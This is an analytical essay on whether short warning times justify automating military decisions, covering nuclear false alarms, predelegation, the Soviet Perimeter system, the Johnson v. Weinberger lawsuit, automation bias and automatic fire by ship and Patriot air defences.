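Historians still disagree about how ready the Soviet Union was to launch before incoming missiles landed. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning system improved. Podvig accepts that the Soviet Union could have launched on warning but thinks it would have been extremely risky, since even the new satellites did not give its leaders more time to decide.

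### Four false alarms

Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that each side has come close to launching twice since the late 1970s because its warning system malfunctioned or misidentified something harmless.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live computers. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war had left without him.

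On 3 June 1980 screens showed Soviet missiles again. The number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which again showed nothing. The same thing happened three days later, and engineers traced the fault to a computer chip. The system continually sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had been turning some of the zeros into twos.

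One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Burr describes a call that woke Brzezinski at night with news of 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he heard that other sensors showed no attack. Burr dates the call to 1980 and attributes the alarm to the exercise data, but that mistake happened in November 1979, in the morning, Washington time. The June 1980 alarm did come at night, so his account may combine the two incidents.

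On 26 September 1983, new Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles had left the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had only minutes to judge the alarm, and Soviet radars could not yet have detected any warheads. He looked for visual confirmation of the launches and decided the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered as the heat of missile engines.

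Accounts differ about what Petrov did next. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reports that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig writes that Petrov reported his assessment to the command centre above him. Under the procedure Podvig describes, Petrov's superiors would still have had to evaluate the alarm, and the leaders would normally have waited for explosions before ordering a launch. This makes it less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did.

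On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like the start of an American attack. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said that he activated his nuclear command system in response to the alarm. Within minutes the rocket's course showed that it was not heading for Russia. If the Soviet procedures were still in force, Yeltsin was several steps away from a launch, and a single rocket would have been weak grounds for taking them.

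### Judgement or luck

People judged all four alarms correctly, but that does not show that human judgement is reliable. With only a 50% chance of being right each time, they would still have judged all four correctly one time in sixteen. Any list of false alarms is also biased towards those that people judged correctly, because if one had led to nuclear war, there would probably be nobody left to compile the list.

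Such lists also leave out many dull successes. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* describes an incident in January 1978 at a radar station near Irkutsk that was preparing for a visit by a senior Communist Party official. Someone ran a simulation of a missile strike, and the warning system reported a Chinese missile heading for the Soviet Union. Adding cases like this would improve the human record, though a hidden near-disaster would worsen it. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

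In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, and officers found it in the few minutes they had by checking the sensors. A machine with a simple rule that satellites and radars must both report an attack would have rejected both of those alarms, and Petrov's too. These cases are good evidence for having independent sensors and taking the time to consult them, but weaker evidence that a person must do the consulting.

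Petrov's reasoning is harder to put into a rule. He relied on what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start, which was not in the satellite data. But he could have been wrong, because an enemy might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, especially if it knew that Soviet officers ignored small attacks.

The 1980 fault was also easy to understand once engineers had found it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be sure its assessment is right. An officer could reasonably distrust a screen on which the number of missiles kept jumping, but it would be much harder to catch the errors of a program that had learned to give steady, plausible and wrong answers.

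None of the four alarms came when leaders already expected an attack within hours. The autumn of 1983 was very tense, which is one reason Chatham House, a British research institute, compares that year's alarm with the one in 1995. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so one faulty sensor could lead officers who followed the rule perfectly to confirm an attack that was not happening.

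### Who can launch on warning today

The United States still keeps its Minuteman missiles ready to launch within minutes. George W. Bush criticised this as a candidate and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but neither changed the posture. Burr notes that since 1996 Congress has barred the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States could launch while under attack but did not rely on doing so, and that its forces could withstand a first strike. This policy is close to Reagan's 1981 position, but it does not bind later presidents.

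Russia now mentions launch on warning openly. In its published doctrine of 2020, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia or its allies, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig takes this as a clear sign that Russia might act on warning data alone. But he suspects the wording is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain, because the geography that made the Soviet Union cautious has not changed.

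Russia's early-warning satellites may not be adequate either. In December 2025 Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one appeared to be working, though he soon added that the others might "not be dead yet".

China has changed the most. It long planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, but the Pentagon believes China is working towards what it calls an *early-warning counterstrike*, a launch before the first enemy warhead explodes. China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and it has large radars that can check their warnings. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in such a counterstrike. Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that these sensors and the chain of command are better evidence of the change in Chinese doctrine than the growing number of warheads.

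The Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles. Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* notes that satellite analysts have not confirmed this, and warns that moving to launch on warning would cut China's decision time from hours to minutes. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first and has affirmed that people must control the decision to use them. But if it launched on a false alarm, it would break its no-first-use promise while believing it was retaliating.

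Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the American decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their study is one of more than 100 Chinese studies used in a *New York Times* investigation, which La Nouvelle Tribune summarises in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

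It is not obvious why faster American decisions should frighten China. A president planning a first strike can take as long as he likes, and a president responding to an attack could use the time saved to check the warning. Faster decisions would threaten China mainly if American forces had just located a mobile missile and wanted to hit it before it moved.

The more serious fear in these studies is that AI will help the United States find and destroy Chinese missiles, although La Nouvelle Tribune stresses that the investigation does not show that AI can do this yet. China has been following Schelling's remedy by spreading its weapons between silos, mobile launchers and submarines. If its leaders stop believing that hidden missiles will stay hidden, launch on warning will look more attractive to them, even if the Americans make their decisions slowly.

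## Proposals to automate the nuclear launch decision

Launch on warning works only if the leader who must decide is alive and can reach the forces in time. Governments that doubted their leaders could do this arranged other ways to give the order. President Eisenhower gave his commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built a reserve system, Perimeter, to send a launch order even if its leaders were dead. Some people have proposed letting a machine order a launch by itself, though there is no good evidence that any government has adopted this.

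| | What leaders do beforehand | What must happen next | Who orders the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predelegation (United States, from 1957)** | Give commanders written authority | A nuclear attack, with no time or no way to get the president's decision | A senior commander |
| **Perimeter (Soviet Union, 1980s)** | Switch the system on in a crisis | Nuclear explosions, and no contact with the leadership | On most accounts, officers on duty |
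| **Full automation (proposed)** | Approve a rule for responding | Sensor data that satisfy the rule | Nobody |

### Commanders with authority in advance

In 1957 Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him or he could not respond to a nuclear attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. A 1959 memo from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the head of Strategic Air Command limited this authority to cases where "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his stand-in.

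So lack of time was one of the official reasons for predelegation from the start. But a commander still had to look at what was happening and conclude that the condition applied. He might judge badly, but he could also notice something the memo did not cover.

By 1968 the instructions were outdated. Records declassified decades later show that they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. That October President Lyndon Johnson changed them to allow a limited response, to require a conventional reply to a conventional attack, and to stop commanders from automatically striking both countries. A launch program could also become outdated, and there would be no commander who might hesitate to attack a country that had not taken part in the attack.

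### Perimeter and its crew

The Soviet Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the "dead hand", included a reserve command post that could order a launch after losing contact with Moscow. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, by most accounts, launch authority would then pass to local commanders, and rockets carrying radio transmitters would fly over the country broadcasting the order.

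Former Soviet officials have disagreed about how much of the Perimeter system was automatic, and Horowitz notes a dispute over whether it was ever fully deployed. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on it, said that a crew in a deep bunker would make the final launch decision. According to him, designers had considered a version with no crew, but the Soviet leadership did not adopt it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but he did not make clear what its crew does.

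The crew is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because the officers could refuse to launch but would have little evidence to justify refusing. By the time they had to act, they would know that their leaders had switched the system on, that nobody in Moscow was answering, and that the sensors had registered explosions. They could not telephone anyone to find out more.

Perimeter is a poor precedent for the speed argument because it was supposed to act only after the first explosions, in case the Soviet leaders had been killed. Yarynich thought it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who got an ambiguous alarm could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the alarm proved real and he was killed. This use of partly automatic equipment to make waiting safer is close to Schelling's remedy.

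The United States automated part of the same task. Horowitz writes that a person had to activate its Emergency Action Message system, which then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. Sending an order that a person has already given is much easier for a machine than deciding whether to give one.

### Clifford Johnson sues the defence secretary

In 1984 an American court had to consider whether a very short deadline means that a machine in effect makes the launch decision, even if a person formally keeps it. Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University who came from London, had been alarmed by the deployment of American cruise missiles to Britain. Backed by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and asked the court to declare launch on warning in peacetime unconstitutional.

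Johnson's definition covered any procedures for launching nuclear missiles on an electronic warning before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. He alleged that the response time was too short for the president or his agents to exercise competent judgement, and that this gave the whole procedure an "essentially autonomous character". He did not claim that a computer could legally fire the missiles.

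Johnson raised two constitutional objections. The first was that only Congress can declare war, and a launch after a false alarm would start one without its approval. The second was that the president commands the armed forces and would be surrendering that power to a computer. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, told the appeal judges that a vote in Congress could resolve the first objection but not the second.

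Hart and Goldwater had investigated the June 1980 alarms for the Senate, and Johnson attached their *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* to his complaint. The report counted 3,703 routine conferences, about seven a day, held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess sensor detections. Brisson quoted this figure and presented the conferences as thousands of false alerts, but the government could have used the same figure to show that officers were well practised at dismissing such alerts.

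A district judge threw the case out in July 1984. He said that it raised political issues which courts were not competent to decide.

Johnson appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case in San Francisco a year later. In the transcript of *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), both sides make many of the arguments that later appeared in the debate about AI. John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should be discussing launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens).

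One of the judges thought that Penrose was avoiding Johnson's theory and restated it for him. If a computer would decide whether to strike, the last human decision was to install the system. Installing it was therefore effectively a declaration of war, to take effect if something happened that no leader controlled. Penrose replied that Congress must have approved any such system, since it would have paid for it. The judge answered that paying for something did not count as approval under the Constitution.

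Another exchange helped the government more. A judge imagined foreign bombers crossing the American coast in about 1940. Penrose agreed that the president could send up fighters, and even bomb the airfield the planes had come from, without first convening Congress. This is a good answer to Johnson's first objection but not to his second, because the president in the judge's example still makes the decision.

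Penrose then made the speed argument, saying that a missile fired from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes that year and perhaps 90 seconds the next. He said Johnson's reading of the Constitution would stop the country from building anything able to respond. A judge remarked that such technology could be a powerful deterrent.

But Penrose's example supported Johnson's argument. The 1981 study of a 3.5-minute attack had already ruled out a presidential decision in that time, so a system that could respond in three minutes would have to act without one. Penrose also left out the American submarines at sea, which would survive the loss of Washington. They would still need an order from someone, a problem of succession and communications that predelegation and Perimeter were meant to solve.

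In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give "advisory" opinions on policies that may not exist. This seemed to leave room for a plaintiff with better evidence, while the district judge's reason would have blocked any such case.

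The 1979 launch-under-attack option was such evidence, but it was secret. Johnson might still have lost even with the documents that the National Security Archive later published. They show that the United States had prepared to launch on warning if the president ordered it, but they are far from proving that a computer would make the decision.

Johnson lost again in 1988, when the same court decided a later appeal in an opinion by Judge Beezer. The Northern District of California cited that decision in its 2015 ruling in *The Republic of the Marshall Islands v. The United States of America*, which held that a general fear of nuclear weapons is not the kind of individual injury that lets someone sue, because everyone faces the same danger.

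Before Johnson, the magazine Science for the People had also claimed that launch on warning would leave the decision "entirely to machines", though it said that the most discussed version gave the president a yes or a no. Borning (1987), a computer scientist who studied failures in these systems, accepted that short warning times made computers necessary for analysing the data and controlling communications. By the mid-1980s, then, few people disputed that computers had to do the analysis. People disagreed about whether a president who had a few minutes and could only accept or reject the result was still deciding.

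### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They wrote that new Russian and Chinese weapons, especially hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would carry out responses chosen beforehand.

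Despite the name, this system differed from Perimeter. It would have to work during the few minutes of the attack, when the only evidence might be a warning, whereas Perimeter was meant to wait for explosions. A president would choose the responses in advance, as Eisenhower did, but Eisenhower left it to a commander to recognise when his instructions applied. In Lowther and McGiffin's system a program would do that, and warning systems have repeatedly failed at telling whether an attack is under way.

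The proposal met strong opposition. Luke O'Brien replied on the same site that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the country did not need such a system. He wanted the armed forces to use much more AI, but not in nuclear command and control.

Lowther and McGiffin's case, like Penrose's, depends on a late response being useless, but a late response from submarines is still useful as long as somebody can order them to fire. Faster enemy missiles might therefore justify better communications, clearer rules of succession and perhaps some predelegation well before they justified automatic retaliation.

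Other writers worried more about how AI might affect people's fears than about giving a machine launch authority. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND held workshops with nuclear and AI specialists for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They warned that AI could make deterrence less stable even if it did not work very well. A government that believes its rival's software can find its mobile missiles has a reason to use them early, even if the belief is wrong. They also thought better intelligence might eventually make both sides more secure.

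The political scientist James Johnson, who draws explicitly on Schelling, argued in *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines* (2020) that even software that only gives advice could be very destabilising if planners come to see it as a cure for the failings of human judgement. In terms of Schelling's second model, software that makes weak evidence look conclusive could lower a government's threshold for acting without anyone deciding to lower it.

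### Confidence in the ability to retaliate

Horowitz expects some nuclear powers to feel more pressure to automate than others. If short warning time were enough to push governments into automation, the pressure would be much the same for all of them, since missiles fly equally fast towards each. He argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. A state with missiles safely at sea gains little from a faster but less reliable response.

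Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of Air Force nuclear bombers said he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory remain off an enemy coast for years. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation even more tempting.

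Poseidon also shows that states may want to remove people for reasons other than speed. Without a crew that needs food and rest, a vessel can stay hidden for longer, which might make retaliation more certain. But nobody is aboard to notice if something goes wrong.

AI could also weaken the confidence the thesis depends on. Drones and software might track mobile missile launchers in near real time, and sensors in narrow seas, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will be enough for a first strike any time soon. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass on the positions and hit each target before it moved. Small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly through water, so following submarines would take better batteries as well as better software.

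His account of conventional war is closer to the speed argument. If AI makes armies faster, a government may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or predelegation, without giving a machine any authority over the weapons. Horowitz answers that nuclear planners have always allowed for a conventional war going badly. This is reassuring only if their plans assume that the war could go badly within hours.

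He calls the thesis a prediction because there is little evidence yet about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. The older cases give it mixed support. Eisenhower delegated authority in the 1950s, when bombers were vulnerable, as the thesis would suggest. But the launch-under-attack option came in 1979, when American submarines could already retaliate. Planners with a secure second-strike force may therefore still have other reasons to act quickly, such as their choice of targets.

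Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack but were less sure that anybody would survive to give the order, so they built Perimeter. For Horowitz's thesis to fit this case, confidence in a second strike has to include confidence in the chain of command. A government worried about losing its leaders can gain that confidence by protecting several people who are able to give the order, which seems safer than building a program that can launch missiles.

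### Would any leader give up the decision?

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch decision to a machine, now or in the future. Its technical argument is that an enemy could try to fool the software by manipulating its inputs, and that there are no data from nuclear wars to train it on. The main argument is political. Using nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and politicians are confident in their own judgement. In a democracy, a leader who proposed handing the decision to AI could expect to lose office. A dictator would be even less willing to share it, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

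The commentary adds that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. They want it for problems like finding hidden launchers among thousands of moving objects, where they must search and strike quickly, over and over for weeks. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen long in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI to make nuclear decisions.

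This is persuasive about leaders who expect to be alive and in charge, but less so about leaders who expect to be dead. Eisenhower was as confident in his own judgement as most presidents, yet he gave the decision to others in case he couldn't make it. The Soviet leaders were autocrats, yet they approved Perimeter. Neither gave a machine the final say, so the commentary's narrow claim still holds, but both cases show that leaders will hand over the decision if the alternative seems to be no retaliation at all.

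Horowitz also suggests that automation might appeal more to autocrats than to democratic leaders, because autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and machines controlled from the capital cannot join a coup. He is writing mainly about conventional forces. A dictator who wanted personal control of nuclear weapons might welcome machines that carried out his orders without officers in between, but still refuse to let a machine act without his order.

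The AI Frontiers commentary argues that weapons that leave people less time are a greater danger. Hypersonic glide weapons are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before they are detected. The commentary says this could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to under 10 minutes. That is probably too simple for a country with good warning satellites, which can detect the engines of the rocket that launches the glide weapon. Such a country would mainly lose time after radar confirmation, though that is still a serious loss.

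People also decide badly when hurried. The commentary points out that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days. Kennedy's advisers had time to think of better ones. The commentary recommends regulating hypersonic weapons before worrying about AI with launch authority. That would be an attempt to give leaders back the time that, according to the speed argument, they have lost.

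### Faster detection and automation bias

AI might also give decision-makers more time directly. Horowitz argues that if software recognises a launch faster than officers can, the person deciding could use the minutes saved to think more carefully and might avoid reacting to a false warning. Suppose that assessment takes four of the roughly eight minutes that the American timetable leaves after radar confirmation, and that software could do it in one. Everyone else would then have about seven minutes instead of four.

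But the extra minutes help only if people use them to question the assessment, and there is a lot of evidence that people question machines too little.

Horowitz cites experiments on this automation bias by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Some people monitored a set of instruments alone, and others had help from a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people with the aid did worse. They tended to miss events that the aid did not report, and they often took the wrong action when the aid recommended it, even though other instruments that were always right showed that it was wrong.

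A nuclear warning officer is in a similar position, but his machine's mistakes are harder to find. Suppose a warning program produces a convincing false report on one day in a thousand. If the officer catches nine out of ten of these, he passes on a false report one day in 10,000. If he has come to trust the program and catches only one in ten, he passes one on nine days in 10,000, even though there is still a human in the loop.

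Adding more people to the launch decision may not help much. If the first officer mistakes a false alarm for a real attack once in 10,000 days, and a general and the president each independently catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, a false alarm would get past all three once in a million days. But if the general sees the same screen as the officer, and the president hears only the general's summary, both may repeat the officer's mistake.

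Horowitz expects the danger to change as a technology matures. At first people overrate the technology, and automation bias is at its worst. After some disappointments they may trust it too little, even while it improves, and officers might ignore good software that correctly identified an alarm as false. Eventually people learn from experience how much to trust it. Horowitz accepts that a little too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against too much trust.

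The last stage is difficult to apply to nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they see the weather the next day. Warning officers see many false alarms but no real attacks, so their training has to rely on simulations. They can learn how often the software raises false alarms, but they may never learn how reliably it detects a real attack.

### What governments have promised

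Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, which Horowitz quotes, committed the United States to a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment as well as the launch itself. But the review stated one administration's policy, which a later president can replace. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control that same year in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

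In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was valuable mainly because China had not made it before with the United States. It was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. AI Frontiers is also sceptical of it, arguing that agreeing was easy because neither leader would ever have considered letting machines decide. Russia had made no comparable promise to the United States.

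Congress has also been cautious. In 2023 a bipartisan group of legislators introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which did become law, calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. It is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban on spending.

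International texts have gone less far than individual governments' promises. The first version of an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, published in February 2023, included human control of nuclear weapons. The later version, which about sixty countries have endorsed, left it out. In autumn 2025, more than a hundred states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. Their votes show how hard it will be to turn separate promises into a common rule, but they do not show that either government plans to automate its launches.

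All these promises would rule out the fully automatic system in the last row of the table, at least if "control" means approving the particular launch. They would not clearly rule out the other two, because a commander acting on Eisenhower's authority and an officer in the Perimeter bunker are both people. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose responses months before an attack, and a government willing to stretch the word might argue that this counts as control.

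The promises also do not resolve Clifford Johnson's complaint. A government could keep all of them and still give its president a machine's assessment, two options prepared by another program, and four minutes to choose. For the choice to be real, the government would have to specify what evidence reaches the president independently of the machine, who has authority to declare an alarm false, and what happens if the president does nothing. What happens then depends mostly on the weapons. If waiting an hour means losing the ability to retaliate, an officer who doubts the alarm will find it very hard to say no, however firmly his government has promised that he may.

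Rivals can verify little about human control over an automated launch system. An inspector could confirm that someone sits at the console, but could not observe the rule for when that person should overrule the machine, just as the alarm settings in Schelling's second model cannot be observed. Rivals can more easily observe how many submarines a country has and whether it has built spare command posts, which also do more to determine how long the person at the console can safely wait.

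## The speed argument in autonomous weapons, missile defence and cyber defence

No government is known to let a machine order a nuclear launch, but navies and armies have let machines fire at incoming missiles for decades. The speed argument is strongest in missile defence because its first three steps are often plainly true: the missile arrives faster than people can deliberate, a late response may mean losing the ship, and a machine can fire in time.

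### A minute to defend a ship

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres away. It then hits in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text for American naval technicians, gives less than a minute between detecting such a missile and engaging it. The system it describes links a ship's sensors and weapons and automates the whole sequence up to firing. Most American cruisers and destroyers carry a more powerful system, Aegis. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says that Aegis compresses the same sequence into seconds, with operators selecting the weapon.

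A ship may have "mere seconds" to engage a ballistic missile, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*. The paper favours "command by negation", in which a subordinate goes ahead unless a superior objects.

Crews delegate by writing rules before the fight. The Navy calls these rules "doctrine", and a military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes how people enter them by hand to select the combat system's automatic reactions. A captain might let the system fire at anything that approaches from the north, below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, and require a person's approval for everything else. The system can then fire without further approval, but only at the places, times and kinds of object the captain chose in advance.

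Even opponents of autonomous weapons treat these systems differently from others. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that Goalkeeper and Phalanx, two rapid-firing guns that shoot down incoming projectiles, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Part of the reason, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, is that such weapons are mostly defensive, often stay in one place near their operator, and attack only a fixed type of target. Watts told a parliamentary inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that British forces have used them against time-sensitive attacks "within certain control parameters" for decades.

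American policy makes a similar exception. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before anyone develops or fields it. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they do not select people as targets.

Schelling's remedy helps only a little here. A navy can make waiting less dangerous by adding decoys and escorts or keeping its ships further from the enemy's launchers. But a crew cannot count on surviving a hit, so it cannot wait for one to find out whether the missile was real.

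### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complicated and too brief for anyone to control step by step.

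An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley thought near-total automation was reasonable for Safeguard, since almost anything it detected in such a war would be a warhead. But Patriot monitors lower, busier airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, then came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

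During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But American units made 11 engagements in all, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and in the other two they shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, a crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. It was a British Tornado returning to base. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many faults behind the mistake. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, when it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should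 have marked it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning its aircrew. The battery had no codes for a second, simpler identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American inquiry found they had followed the rules.

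Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss. The British findings point more towards the training, since the crew had a minute available but had learned not to use it.

Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired on it. Two units on the same side had each treated the other as a threat, a small example of Schelling's problem.

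Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, to allow a second check before anything fired. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire, and it launched an interceptor that found a Navy F-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

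Friendly aircraft also greatly outnumbered the missiles, with some 41,000 flights to nine missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The two mistakes amounted to only about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of the engagements, for the same reason that most alarms about rare attacks are false. The Board recommended giving operators more control, and said that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting.

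After the F-18 incident the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but no more missiles came, so this was never tested. The restriction reduced the risk of another friendly-fire accident but increased the risk of failing to stop an attack.

Hawley does not conclude that people should approve every shot, because a crew facing dozens of missiles at once would be overwhelmed. But he found that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He had warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator told him years later that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

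### What a mistaken interception costs

Schelling's rule for attacking can be adapted to firing an interceptor. A crew should fire when the odds that the target is hostile exceed the loss from wrongly firing divided by the loss from wrongly holding fire. Suppose a ship has 300 people aboard and the only friendly object it might hit is a two-seat aircraft. If only lives count and a hit would kill everyone on the ship, the crew should fire when the odds are better than 2 to 300, which is a probability of about 0.7 per cent. A fast machine that is often wrong may still save lives in that situation.

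If the object might be an airliner carrying 290 people, the chance of an attack has to be almost 50 per cent to justify firing. The second crew therefore needs far better evidence than the first, even though the ship and the missile are the same. This makes the case for automatic fire much weaker near a civilian air route than in empty ocean.

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less human control*, and the failures they describe include the shooting down of three airliners. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. A Russian-made missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298, and Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176. People gave the order to fire in all three cases. On the *Vincennes*, the Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but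 members of the crew reported that it was descending. An Iranian general said that the operator in 2020 could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

These disasters show that keeping a person in the loop does not make a rushed decision safe. They were far smaller than a nuclear war, and none led the victims' governments to retaliate immediately. A mistaken interception destroys one object, and investigators can examine the wreckage. A Patriot operator can also abort the interceptor in flight, which nobody can reliably do with a nuclear missile. The comparison is less reassuring if the destroyed aircraft belongs to a nuclear-armed rival during a crisis.

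### Three minutes to stop a missile over the enemy's territory

A defence that attacks a long-range missile in its *boost phase*, while its engines are still burning, has even less time to consult anyone, because a modern solid-fuelled missile burns for only about three minutes. During that phase the missile is bright, slow and easy to find, and has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

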